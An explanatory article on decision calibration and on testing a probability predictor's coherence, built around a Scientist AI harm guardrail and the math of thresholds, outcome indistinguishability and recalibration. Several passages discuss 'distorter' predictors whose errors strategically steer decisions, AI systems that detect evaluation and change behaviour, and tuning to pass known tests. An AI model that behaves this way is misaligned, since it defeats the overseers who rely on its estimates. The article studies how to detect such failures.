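# Decision calibration and testing a predictor's coherence where decisions depend on it

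## Why a predictor's answers cannot all be tested

A predictor takes a question, together with some context, and returns a probability. Insurers, lenders and weather services have long used predictors that answer one kind of question repeatedly, and they grade them by waiting for the outcomes. A predictor that accepts any true-or-false statement in ordinary language is much harder to grade, because it can be asked more questions than anyone could check and many of the outcomes never become known. Its users therefore have to choose which answers to check. An obvious choice is to check the answers where an error would change what somebody does. Decision calibration, a standard of accuracy tied to the decisions people base on predictions, makes this idea precise.

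One design for a predictor of this kind is the Scientist AI, which is still being developed by LawZero, a non-profit organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the core design. The predictor receives a query, which consists of a context x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true given x. It is trained to match a Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior over possible explanations of the world and conditioning on a fixed body of data. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers, and in that sense it has no stake in outcomes. A guardrail then queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if an answer is released or an action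 is taken, and blocks the answer or action when that probability passes a threshold. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a list of steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and the user gets the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number.

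### Predictions, losses and actions

A forecaster is calibrated if, among cases given the same probability, the event happens as often as that probability states. For example, a forecaster is calibrated at 30% if it rains on three in ten of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, not single cases, and checking it requires knowing the outcomes.

A predictor is coherent if its answers agree with one another under the rules of probability. If it gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3, it must give no rain 0.7, and it cannot give "rain and strong wind" more than 0.3. A coherence test checks relations like these between linked queries, so it doesn't require knowing the outcome. But a coherent predictor can still be badly wrong, for example by giving rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.9 and no rain 0.1.

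A loss function gives the cost of each action under each outcome. For a guardrail it can be a table of four numbers, in whatever unit the decision maker cares about:

| Action | Harm would follow | No harm would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 0 |
| Block | 1 | 1 |

The best action under a prediction is the one with the lowest expected loss, calculated as if the stated probability were correct. If the predictor returns 0.03 for harm, allowing has an expected loss of 3 and blocking has a loss of 1, so the best action is to block. An action region is the set of predictions that lead a given decision maker to the same action. With this table, harm probabilities below 0.01 form the "allow" region, and those of 0.01 or more form the "block" region. At exactly 0.01 the two actions have the same expected loss, and the guardrail blocks.

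### The threshold on predicted harm

The boundary at 0.01 depends only on the losses from blocking and from harm. If blocking has a loss of b, harm has a loss of h and the predicted probability of harm is p, then allowing the action has an expected loss of p × h, so blocking is best when p ≥ b/h. With b = 1 and h = 100, this threshold is 0.01. If blocking a harmful action instead has no loss, because nobody wanted the action, the expected loss of blocking is (1 − p) × b and the threshold becomes b/(b + h), which is about 0.0099 for the same values. The difference is negligible whenever harm is much worse than a refusal.

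The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how bad harm would have to be, relative to a refusal, to justify a given threshold. An operator who blocks only at probabilities of 30% or higher is treating harm as a little over three times as bad as a refusal. LawZero calls 30% clearly much too high for a deadly toxin. The formula supports this, because if the harm is a million times as bad as a refusal, the guardrail should block at any probability of one in a million or higher.

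The guardrail in the Scientist AI proposal instead uses the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set amount α or more, compared with giving no answer. An α of 0.69, for example, corresponds to a doubling of the odds. With that setting, the guardrail withholds an answer that would raise the probability of harm from 1% to about 2%, or from 20% to about 33%. Releasing an answer is worthwhile as long as the added probability of harm stays below b/h, so these two cut-offs correspond to b/h ratios of about 0.01 and 0.13. A fixed α therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed b/h. Bengio and colleagues treat α as a setting that designers choose conservatively, to allow for errors in the estimates.

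Because the decision depends on a threshold, some errors add much more loss than others. An error changes the decision only when the stated and correct probabilities fall on different sides of b/h. It then adds an expected loss equal to the difference between p × h and b, where p is now the correct probability. With the values in the table above, stating 0.60 when 0.30 is correct adds no loss, because the guardrail blocks the action either way. Stating 0.008 when 0.012 is correct lets the action through and adds an expected loss of 0.2. Stating 0.005 when 0.30 is correct also lets it through, but adds 29.

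Which errors matter depends on the options available to the decision maker. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the design, allows the guardrail to hand ambiguous or high-risk cases to humans. Suppose that review adds a loss of 0.2 and lets one harm in ten through, and that stopping a harmful action after review adds no further loss. The expected loss from review is then 0.2 + 10p, where p is the probability of harm. Allowing is now best when p is below about 0.002, review is best from there up to 0.08, and blocking is best above that. Because 0.01 is no longer a boundary between decisions, an error that moves the estimate from 0.012 to 0.008 no longer changes the decision.

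### The number of queries

If a predictor answers questions about only 1,000 statements, checking each answer by itself is feasible. Checking how the answers fit together is much harder, because the statements form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 triples.

Triples need to be tested as well as pairs, because a predictor's answers can be coherent in every pair and still be incoherent together. For example, a predictor might give each of three candidates for one seat a 0.5 probability of winning, and give any two of them winning together a probability of 0. Every pair passes, since two candidates who cannot both win can each have a probability of 0.5. The three together fail because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot sum to 1.5. Similarly, four statements can pass in every group of three but fail together, and the same is true for larger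 groups.

Contexts multiply the number of tests. Suppose each context can assert, deny or leave open each of ten background facts, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 contexts. The pairs now require about 29.5 billion tests and the triples about 9.8 trillion. At a thousand tests a second, the pairs would take most of a year and the triples about 311 years. A real system would face far more than 1,000 statements and ten facts. In the 2026 paper, the query language includes every combination of statements built with "not" and "and", as well as statements about the predictor's own released answers. Bengio and colleagues call the number of queries "typically astronomically large".

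When a population is too large to inspect, testers usually sample it at random. If 3,000 randomly chosen tests turn up no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one test in a thousand would fail. But that bound still allows more than 29 million failures among the 29.5 billion pair tests, and they could be concentrated among the queries on which somebody's safety depends. The accuracy result in the 2026 paper has the same limit. It holds over the distribution of queries that the system meets in use, and the paper acknowledges that after any finite amount of training the predictor may be overconfident on rare queries.

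There are fewer observed outcomes than tests that need them. Some statements, such as those about a person's intentions, can't be checked by direct observation. When a guardrail blocks an action, nobody learns whether harm would have followed. Even a full record of outcomes is weak evidence about small probabilities. If the predictor returns 0.1% for each of 100 actions and the correct figure is 1%, there is still about a 37% chance that no harm occurs and the record looks fine. Under the table of costs above, 0.1% and 1% fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so this error would change the decision.

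*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that nobody can test an AI system in every context. It proposes estimating the risk of each candidate action when it comes up and rejecting those whose risk is too high. Developers then don't have to test the agent everywhere, but safety depends on risk estimates from a predictor with just as many possible queries.

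### Ignorance, limited computation and distortion

Whether a test can detect a wrong answer depends on why the answer is wrong. If the cause is ignorance, meaning thin data or a bad prior, even a perfectly computed posterior gives the wrong probability, and coherence tests cannot detect the error because that posterior is coherent. Caution helps somewhat. The 2024 paper describes a committee of experts whose theories fit the data equally well. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. If nine of ten experts see no risk and the tenth sees a 5% risk, the average is 0.5%, and a guardrail with a 1% threshold allows the action. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate blocks the action, and the true risk cannot exceed that estimate. Bengio and colleagues refine this approach by weighting each theory by its plausibility. Their bounds hold only with some probability, and only if the prior included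 the correct theory.

A predictor can also fail because it lacks the computing power to work out an answer that the data settle. For example, two facts about chemistry may jointly imply that a recipe works, but the network never combines them. Coherence tests can catch errors of this sort, because a network that reaches related answers by separate shortcuts will often return inconsistent numbers. More computation should also shrink these errors, so a tester can look for them by giving the network more computation and checking whether its answers change.

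Distortion is the remaining cause. A distorter is a predictor whose errors push decisions in a consistent direction, either through strategy or because of how someone selected it. Suppose a company trains fifty versions of a guardrail and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints about blocked requests. All fifty make errors near the threshold, some too high and some too low. The version the company keeps probably errs low, so it will let through actions that a typical version would have stopped. It can be a distorter even if no one at the company wanted this and nothing in the network represents it as a goal. Under the Scientist AI proposal, developers may not choose between versions of the predictor based on how things turned out after deployment.

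Bengio and colleagues also look to behaviour. They write that intention is hard to be sure of but has a recognisable signature, behaviour that reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. If twenty answers near a threshold are each as likely to err high as low, independently of one another, all twenty err low about once in a million times. That figure depends heavily on independence, though. A dataset with no record of a certain poison could pull down all twenty answers about it through plain ignorance. If the decision maker's costs changed and the threshold moved, a strategic distorter's errors would move with it, while errors from a gap in the data would stay where they were. Likewise, the errors of the company's guardrail would have fallen elsewhere if the company had selected on something other than complaints. Checking this means repeating the training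 under a different selection rule, which few testers have the resources to do.

The formal safety argument for the Scientist AI covers only coordinated errors, not harm from honest, uncoordinated ones. Testers have to look for both, because a toxin is just as deadly if it gets through for lack of data. Testing where an error would change an action looks sensible for errors caused by ignorance or limited computation, because those don't depend on which queries are tested, but a distorter's errors may. The 2026 paper cites evidence that some current AI systems detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Tests can also mislead without any such detection. If developers tune a guardrail until it passes a known set of tests, it will be accurate on that set, but the tuning gives no assurance about other queries. The set also reveals which harms the testers fear and roughly where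 their thresholds lie. Anyone who can run only a limited number of tests therefore has to decide both which queries to test and how much to reveal by that choice.

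## Decision calibration: accuracy only where actions change

A guardrail that either allows or blocks turns every probability into one of two actions, so most of the detail in the probability has no effect. Decision calibration also ignores much of that detail. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard for classifiers, which assign a probability to each of several classes. In its main example, a company sells the same classifier to many healthcare providers. The classifier takes a photograph of a skin lesion and returns a probability for each possible disease. The providers offer different treatments and weigh mistakes differently, and the company doesn't know their loss functions. Each provider wants to know whether it can safely act as if the probabilities were correct.

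### The definition

Let X be the input, Y the actual outcome, and p̂(X) the predicted probabilities. A decision rule δ turns a prediction into an action, and ℓ is a loss function. Let Ŷ be a second outcome, drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. If the predictor assigns rain a probability of 0.3, then Ŷ is rain 30% of the time, regardless of the actual weather.

Take a set of loss functions and a set of decision rules. The predictor is decision calibrated for them if, for every ℓ and every δ that share the same available actions,

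E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

Each E averages over the inputs the decision maker sees and over the outcomes. The left side is the simulated loss, which the decision maker can compute before learning any outcome, and the right side is the true loss. The set of rules usually consists of the best rule for each loss function in the loss class, meaning the rule that always takes the best action under the prediction.

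For example, suppose blocking has a loss of 1 and harm has a loss of 10, so a guardrail blocks when the predicted probability of harm is 0.10 or more. It receives chemistry and software questions equally often. The predictor gives every chemistry question a 0.02 chance of harm and every software question 0.06, but the true rates are 0.06 for chemistry and 0.02 for software. Both forecasts are wrong by a factor of three, so the predictor isn't calibrated in the ordinary sense. Both are also below 0.10, so the guardrail releases answers to both kinds of question. Across these answers, the predicted and true rates of harm both average 0.04. The simulated loss and the true loss are therefore both 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, so the predictor is decision calibrated for this loss function.

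Correcting the two forecasts would not change any action, because both true rates are below 0.10. With two groups of equal size and an average of 0.04, neither group's rate could exceed 0.08. But if a tenth of the questions led to harm 40% of the time and the rest never did, the average would still be 0.04, and the guardrail should have blocked that tenth. Zhao and colleagues warn that their definition concerns average loss over a population and guarantees nothing about individual decisions. Ordinary calibration has the same limit, since a predictor that gave all these questions 0.04 would be calibrated.

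The definition is also a little stricter than "accuracy only where actions change" suggests, because it allows errors inside an action region only if they cancel out. If chemistry and software questions both had a true rate of 0.06, releasing the answers would still be right, but the predictor would fail because the simulated loss would be 0.4 and the true loss 0.6. An operator who released 1,000 answers would expect 40 harms and get 60.

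### Outcome indistinguishability

The comparison between simulated and real outcomes comes from *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which starts from an old puzzle about what a probability means for one person. A patient either survives for five years or doesn't, and no observation reveals that the patient's chance was 70%. Dwork and colleagues therefore require that outcomes simulated from the predictions look like the real ones, which people can test.

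A distinguisher is a procedure that receives an individual and an outcome and returns 0 or 1. A predictor passes for a given class of distinguishers if the rate at which each one returns 1 differs by at most ε between real outcomes and outcomes drawn from the predictor's predictions. In the paper's illustration, a medical board receives patient files with either actual survival outcomes or outcomes drawn from a program's predictions, and the board must be unable to tell which. A predictor can pass without giving anyone the correct probability. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can separate them. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 then passes.

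The difficulty of the test depends on what the board may see. It may see only the files, or also the prediction for each patient in them. It may also request predictions for new patients it chooses, or read the program's code. Dwork and colleagues can build fairly small predictors that pass when the board sees at most the predictions on the files. When the board may choose its own queries, the predictor size they can guarantee grows much faster as ε shrinks, because 1/ε² appears in an exponent. They also prove, under assumptions from complexity theory, that some such increase is unavoidable. They take this as an argument for giving auditors query access to risk-scoring programs, not only past predictions. Coherence tests also need query access, because the tester chooses which linked queries to make.

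In decision calibration, the distinguishers are decision makers who compare their total losses under real and simulated outcomes. Their decision rules use only the prediction for each input. This makes them weak distinguishers, so the standard is comparatively easy to meet. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses the same comparison to organise the wider field, treating each measure of calibration error as a way to distinguish simulated outcomes from real ones.

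### No regret and accurate loss estimation

One of the two guarantees decision calibration gives a decision maker is accurate loss estimation. If they follow the best rule for their own loss function, they can work out their average loss in advance. This matters where outcomes arrive late or never, as when a hospital can't follow up all its patients.

The other guarantee is no regret. A decision maker with loss function ℓ does at least as well, on average, by using the best rule for ℓ as by using the best rule for any other loss function in the class. The proof is a chain of three comparisons:

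true loss of own rule = simulated loss of own rule ≤ simulated loss of other rule = true loss of other rule

Both equalities follow from the definition of decision calibration, applied once to each rule. The inequality holds because the decision maker's own rule is chosen to minimise simulated loss. A hospital therefore gains nothing by pretending to be more or less cautious than it is, provided that the pretended loss function is also in the class.

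The last equality combines one decision maker's losses with another's rule. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) write in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* that they could not find a convincing justification for such combinations. Their narrower definition compares simulated and true loss only when each decision maker uses their own best rule. This preserves accurate loss estimation but not the no-regret guarantee.

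An overcautious guardrail shows the difference between the two definitions. The losses are still 1 for blocking and 10 for harm, but the predictor now gives software questions 0.02, which is correct, and chemistry questions 0.20, when their true rate is 0.04. The guardrail blocks every chemistry question. Its simulated and true losses are both 0.6, because the loss from blocking is 1 whether or not harm would have followed. The predictor therefore satisfies the narrower definition for this loss function, even though allowing every question would have led to a loss of only 0.3. It fails the original definition if the loss class includes the loss of a more lenient decision maker, who allows questions with a predicted risk of 0.20. Under that decision maker's rule, the guardrail's simulated loss is 1.1 and its true loss is 0.3.

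The combinations seem worth keeping for this reason, although they are harder to check. To compute the 0.3, a tester needs to know how often the blocked chemistry answers would have led to harm, and ordinary operating records don't contain those outcomes. The records can therefore be enough to estimate losses accurately but not to test the no-regret guarantee.

Neither guarantee makes a predictor informative. A predictor that gives every input the overall outcome frequencies as its probabilities is decision calibrated for every loss function. Acting on its predictions leaves no regret relative to other decision rules, because every rule receives the same uninformative prediction. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), which applies decision calibration to choices that depend on the weather, therefore calls for both a small gap between expected and observed loss and a small observed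 loss.

### Why full calibration needs too much data

Distribution calibration is the strongest ordinary standard for a classifier. It requires that, among all inputs given the same list of class probabilities, each class occurs with its predicted probability. A provider could then trust the predictions under any loss function.

To check this, a tester needs enough outcomes for every distinct list, and the number of lists grows very quickly with the number of classes. Suppose the classifier rounds each probability to the nearest 10%, with the total still 100%. Two classes allow 11 different lists, seven classes allow 8,008, and a thousand classes allow about 3 × 10^23. At 100 cases per list, seven classes require about 800,000 cases. Real classifiers don't round so coarsely, and they may never return the same list twice.

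Engineers therefore usually settle for weaker standards. Confidence calibration applies only to the most likely class. For example, when the classifier gives its top class a probability of 80%, that class should be right 80% of the time. Classwise calibration applies to each class separately. Melanoma should occur in 10% of the cases given a 10% chance of melanoma, and the same should hold for every other disease.

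Zhao and colleagues prove that all three standards are forms of decision calibration, each for a particular class of loss functions, which shows who can rely on each standard. Confidence calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for someone who must either name a class or answer "I don't know". This person loses nothing for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and some fixed amount between 0 and 1 for declining to answer. Classwise calibration corresponds to decisions about whether a case belongs to one particular class, again with the option to decline. Distribution calibration corresponds to every loss function, with any number of actions.

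A clinic usually can't rely on confidence calibration. Suppose that for one group of patients the classifier assigns 60% to a harmless mole, 30% to another harmless growth and 10% to melanoma. If the true frequencies are 60%, 10% and 30%, the top class is right as often as stated. But a clinic that treats when the predicted probability of melanoma is at least 20% would leave the whole group untreated, even though 30% of them have melanoma.

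Classwise calibration would catch that error if it stood alone, but it can miss errors in combinations of classes. Consider four groups of equal size:

| Group | Melanoma, predicted | Melanoma, actual | Carcinoma, predicted | Carcinoma, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| D | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Patients in groups A and B all have a predicted 10% chance of melanoma, and on average 10% of them have it. The other predictions for melanoma and carcinoma also match the actual rates when each disease is checked separately. If a clinic treats any patient whose combined predicted chance of the two cancers is at least 25%, it leaves only group A untreated. The clinic expects 20% of that group to have cancer, but 30% do. Testing decision calibration for this clinic's loss function would reveal the error.

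### Predictions about yes-or-no questions

When a predictor estimates the probability of a single harm, there are only two outcomes, and decision calibration for every possible threshold is the same as ordinary calibration. Derr and colleagues give a self-contained proof because they found the argument in the 2021 paper hard to follow. Their proof assumes that the predictor returns only finitely many different values, which is true of any predictor run on a real computer.

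The proof uses a family of loss functions, one for each threshold q between 0 and 1. A false alarm costs q, a missed harm costs 1 − q and correct actions cost nothing, so the best rule is to block when the predicted probability exceeds q. When q is below every prediction, the guardrail blocks everything, and the simulated and true losses agree only if the average prediction equals the overall rate of harm. (A prediction of exactly zero needs a separate but similar argument.)

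For any other q, let e be the amount by which predictions at or below q overstate harm, measured as a contribution to the overall average. Since the overall average is right, predictions above q must understate harm by the same amount. The simulated loss then exceeds the true loss by (1 − q)e from missed harms and qe from false alarms, for a total of e. If the losses agree, e must be zero, so the predictions at or below q are right on average. The same holds at the next lower value that the predictor uses. Subtracting one group from the other leaves the cases given a single probability, and the predictions for those cases must also be right on average.

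In the earlier example, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.04 separates the two kinds of question and releases only the chemistry answers. The predicted rate of harm for these answers is 2%, but the actual rate is 6%. The predictor therefore fails the decision calibration test at this threshold, although it passes at 0.10.

For yes-or-no predictors, limiting decision makers to two actions does not relax the exact requirement, because two actions with freely chosen losses can produce any threshold. The requirement becomes weaker only if the tester also limits the loss functions, for example by fixing the threshold at 0.10. With many classes, limiting the number of actions is enough to make testing much easier.

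### Averages inside action regions

Zhao and colleagues use this saving in their main result, which covers all loss functions with at most K actions. There are infinitely many such loss functions, so testing them one by one is impossible. Two observations make the problem manageable.

The first concerns a fixed decision rule. The rule sorts all inputs into K groups, one for each action. Within a group the action is always the same, so the loss depends only on how often each outcome occurs. The difference between simulated and true loss is therefore the average error in each class probability, multiplied by the loss for that class and action, and summed over classes and actions. If all these average errors are zero, no loss function can produce a gap. If some are not, the worst loss function is the one that puts its largest costs on the largest errors. The size of the worst gap, relative to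 the size of the losses, is

Σₐ ‖ E[(Ŷ − Y) · 1(δ(p̂(X)) = a)] ‖

Here Y and Ŷ are lists with a 1 for the class that occurs and 0 for the others, and the 1(...) term equals 1 when the rule chooses action a and 0 otherwise. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared average errors. The tester no longer has to search over loss functions for this rule.

The expected loss of an action is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities, so the boundary between two actions lies where their weighted sums are equal. For two classes the boundary is a threshold, for three it is a straight line across the triangle of possible predictions, and for more classes it is a flat surface. Every best rule with K actions therefore divides the predictions into K regions with flat boundaries, and every such division is the best rule for some loss function. A predictor is decision calibrated for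 all K-action loss functions, within a tolerance ε, exactly when no such division makes the sum above larger than ε.

For three actions and seven classes, each division requires only 21 averages, compared with 8,008 lists under coarse rounding. There are infinitely many divisions, but each is described by few parameters, so a moderate sample is enough to estimate the errors for all of them at once. The number of samples needed grows polynomially in the number of actions, the number of classes and 1/ε, and does not depend on how many different predictions the classifier returns.

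Derr and colleagues describe a real predictor that fails this kind of test, the Dropout Early Warning System in Wisconsin's public schools. It predicts each pupil's chance of graduating on time, and officials use the predictions to sort pupils into high, medium and low risk. Within these categories, the average prediction did not equal the graduation rate. But pupils in the high-risk category still graduated less often than the others, so officials could use the categories to decide whom to help first.

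The reduction depends on the losses being weighted sums of the predicted probabilities. Tang, Wu and Wu (2025) point this out in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* and then extend the method to other losses.

### The recalibration algorithm

If a classifier fails the test, the same regions can be used to repair it. Zhao and colleagues start with a trained classifier and a set of inputs with known outcomes, then repeat the following steps:

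1. Search for the division into K regions with the largest total error, using the sum given above.
2. If that total is no more than ε, stop and return the classifier.
3. Otherwise, compute the average of the outcomes minus the predictions within each region.
4. Add that average to every prediction in the region, bring any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it, and return to step 1.

The algorithm corrects the chemistry and software example in one round. With K = 2 and a small ε, the worst division separates 0.02 from 0.06. The average correction is +0.04 for chemistry and −0.04 for software, so the new predictions are 0.06 and 0.02, which are correct. The total error before the correction is about 0.057, counting both harm and no harm as classes. The algorithm would have left the predictions unchanged if the tolerance had been larger than that, or, at any tolerance, if the search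 had covered only the division at 0.10.

The algorithm has to stop because each round lowers the classifier's mean squared error, the average squared distance between predictions and outcomes. Shifting a region's predictions by their average error lowers it by at least the square of that region's contribution to the total calibration error. If the K regions' contributions add up to more than ε, their squares add up to more than ε²/K. The mean squared error starts at no more than 2 and can't fall below zero, so the algorithm runs for at most 2K/ε² rounds, or 600 for three actions and a tolerance of 0.1. The paper states the bound as order K/ε².

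Replacing every prediction with the overall frequencies would also achieve decision calibration, but it would usually make the predictions much less accurate. The algorithm avoids this trivial repair because it lowers the squared error. With a finite sample, the paper guarantees that, with high probability, the squared error rises by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the sample grows.

A problem in which one mistake is much worse than the others needs a smaller tolerance ε, because the permitted gap between simulated and true loss is ε multiplied by the largest norm of any action's loss vector. For a guardrail with a loss of 100 for harm and 1 for a refusal, that norm is 100, so an ε of 0.01 permits a gap of 1, as large as the whole loss from a refusal. Reducing the permitted gap to 0.1 requires an ε of 0.001, which raises the limit on the number of rounds a hundredfold.

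The search in step 1 is the hard part. Moving a boundary slightly doesn't change the total unless the boundary crosses a prediction, and then the total jumps. Small moves therefore usually give no indication of which direction is better, so methods that rely on them don't work. Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp boundaries with soft ones, so that each prediction belongs partly to every region. They can then search by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. A classifier that truly satisfies the soft version of the condition also satisfies the sharp version.

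Gradient descent may still miss the worst division, and the paper's guarantees assume that the search succeeds. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) suggests that this assumption can be hard to satisfy. It studies a related test with sharp thresholds on the combined probability of any group of classes, and shows that, under a hardness assumption from complexity theory, no algorithm can always carry out the test in polynomial time. A search that finds no violation is therefore weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest.

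### Experiments on skin lesions and photographs

Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm in 2021 on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven categories. They trained a neural network to about 90% accuracy and set aside about 15% of the images for recalibration and 10% for the final test. The roughly 1,500 recalibration images were far too few to check distribution calibration, even with predictions rounded to the nearest 10%.

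One experiment used a loss function based on medical knowledge, with two actions, treating or not treating. Leaving a malignant lesion untreated had a high loss, and treating a harmless one had a moderate loss. Before recalibration, the true loss was generally much greater than the loss a hospital would have expected from the predictions. After recalibration, the two almost matched.

The main trial used 500 random loss functions with three actions, with each entry drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Before applying their algorithm, the researchers used temperature scaling, a common method that makes all of a classifier's predictions more or less confident by a single factor. They compared the result with Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible earlier method. Their algorithm reduced both the average and the largest gap between simulated and true loss more than Dirichlet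 calibration did. The decisions themselves improved only slightly. Accuracy rose by 0.40% ± 0.08% on average, and squared error fell by 0.010 ± 0.001.

So the algorithm mostly improved decision makers' estimates of their losses, and only slightly reduced the losses themselves. The random loss functions are also a mild test for safety purposes, because independent draws from a normal distribution seldom produce a loss table like the guardrail's, in which the loss from harm is a hundred times the loss from a refusal.

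The researchers then tested ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using classifiers that others had already tuned heavily for it. They used 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing, and varied the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. The gap between simulated and true loss shrank for every number of classes, though less with 1,000. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.30% and the squared error fell by 0.00173. More classes required more rounds and led to more overfitting, where corrections fit the recalibration images better than new ones. Dirichlet calibration worked with 10 classes but deteriorated much faster as the number grew.

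Zhao and colleagues also recalibrated on clean photographs and tested on corrupted ones. Both the decisions and the estimates of their loss still improved. This is encouraging for predictors used on unfamiliar inputs, but the theorem doesn't cover this case, because its averages are taken over the population the recalibration data came from.

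## Which decisions the guarantee covers, and which it leaves open

Decision calibration holds for a stated loss class, which someone has to choose before testing begins. The narrowest class covers a single known decision, such as whether a guardrail should block a request, which it does when the probability of harm is 0.10 or more. Testing a predictor for one decision takes relatively few outcomes, but the result may not carry over if the operator changes the threshold. At the other extreme, the class can include every decision whose losses lie between 0 and 1, with any number of actions. Nearly anyone could then act on the predictions as they stand, but testers may never collect enough outcomes to confirm that the predictor meets this standard.

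### Changing the threshold

The predictor in the previous section gives chemistry questions a 0.02 chance of harm and software questions 0.06, when the true rates are the other way round. It is decision calibrated for a guardrail with a threshold of 0.10, which releases answers of both kinds. Suppose the operator then decides that harm is 25 times as bad as a refusal, instead of ten times. If harm has a loss of 1, a refusal now has a loss of 0.04, so the threshold falls to 0.04.

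The guardrail still releases the chemistry answers, 6% of which lead to harm, but it now blocks the software answers. Its average loss per question is (0.06 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.05. The operator could reduce this to 0.04 by ignoring the forecasts and either releasing everything, for a loss of (0.06 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.04, or blocking everything, for the same loss. Reversing the guardrail's decisions, so that it blocks chemistry and releases software, would reduce the loss further to (0.04 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.03.

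As the previous section showed, the predictor fails a decision calibration test at a threshold of 0.04. The test catches the error only if the loss class includes a decision maker whose threshold lies between the two forecasts. Thresholds of 0.01 or 0.08 would miss it because each puts both forecasts in the same action region, where the errors cancel. A distorter could also exploit the lack of a threshold between the forecasts.

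A tester who knows the new threshold can catch this error with few outcomes. Telling a 2% rate of harm from a 6% rate, with a 5% chance of error in either direction, takes roughly 240 chemistry outcomes. The operator should collect outcomes before lowering the threshold, because none arrive for software questions once the guardrail blocks them.

### Errors that cancel out

A predictor can also mislead the decision maker it was tested for. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.10, so blocking has a loss of 0.10, and the guardrail receives history and biology questions equally often. The predictor gives history questions a 0.07 chance of harm and biology questions a 0.09 chance. In fact, history answers never lead to harm, and 16% of biology answers do.

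The guardrail releases everything. The predicted and true rates of harm both average 0.08, so the simulated loss equals the true loss and the predictor passes. But blocking the biology questions would have reduced the loss from 0.08 to (0 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.05, so the operator loses an extra 0.03 per question on a decision the guarantee covers.

Adding a slightly more cautious decision maker to the loss class exposes this problem. With a threshold of 0.08, that person releases only the history answers, for which the predicted rate of harm is 7% and the true rate is zero, so the predictor fails. The cautious decision maker's own actions are all correct, because both true rates fall on the same side of 0.08 as the predictions, but the original operator would gain by adopting the cautious rule.

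If the tester knows where to split the forecasts, the test also takes little data. Forty-two history answers with no harms are enough to reject a 7% harm rate at the usual 5% significance level, and about 235 biology outcomes are enough to distinguish a 9% rate from a 16% rate. A tester who doesn't know where the errors cancel has to try every threshold, which for yes-or-no questions amounts to testing ordinary calibration.

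### Calibration decision loss

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure miscalibration by what it costs decision makers. For one decision, they compare the loss from acting on the forecasts with the loss from acting on corrected forecasts. The correction replaces each stated probability p with q(p), the frequency of the event among cases given p. The difference is the calibration fixed decision loss, or CFDL:

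CFDL = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p)) − ℓ(Y, δ(q(p)))]

Here ℓ is the loss function and δ is its best rule. The CFDL is 0.02 for the guardrail whose threshold moved to 0.04, and 0.03 for the guardrail with the history and biology questions. The calibration decision loss, or CDL, is the largest CFDL over all decisions with losses between 0 and 1. It is zero only if the predictor is calibrated. A small CDL means that learning the true frequencies behind the forecasts would reduce any such decision maker's loss only slightly.

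Engineers more often report the expected calibration error, or ECE, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the true frequency. Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

For the chemistry and software predictor, the ECE is 0.04, so the CDL must lie between 0.0016 and 0.08. It is about 0.021, which is the loss incurred by a guardrail with a threshold of 0.06. Hu and Wu also show that the worst two-action decision always accounts for at least half of the CDL. A tester who needs the CDL only to within a factor of two can therefore search over thresholds and ignore decisions with more than two actions.

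The CDL can be much smaller than the ECE because most errors are far from any one decision maker's threshold. Suppose 10,000 forecasts fall into 100 equal buckets spread between 0 and 1, and the forecasts in every bucket are off by 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. Someone who gains 1 when their action matches the outcome, and nothing otherwise, has a threshold of 0.5. Only the roughly 20 buckets within 0.1 of that threshold can lead them to a wrong action, so miscalibration reduces their average payoff by at most 0.04. Hu and Wu use this fact to construct a forecasting algorithm that works even when an adversary picks the outcomes. Over T rounds, its expected CDL shrinks at a rate of about 1/√T, which no algorithm can match for the ECE.

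Swap regret is less demanding than the CFDL, which allows a different correction for each forecast. It measures how much a decision maker could have reduced their loss by replacing one action with another everywhere they took it, so the same replacement applies to all forecasts that led to that action. Releasing both history and biology answers involves no swap regret, since the only alternative is to block both, which would not reduce the loss.

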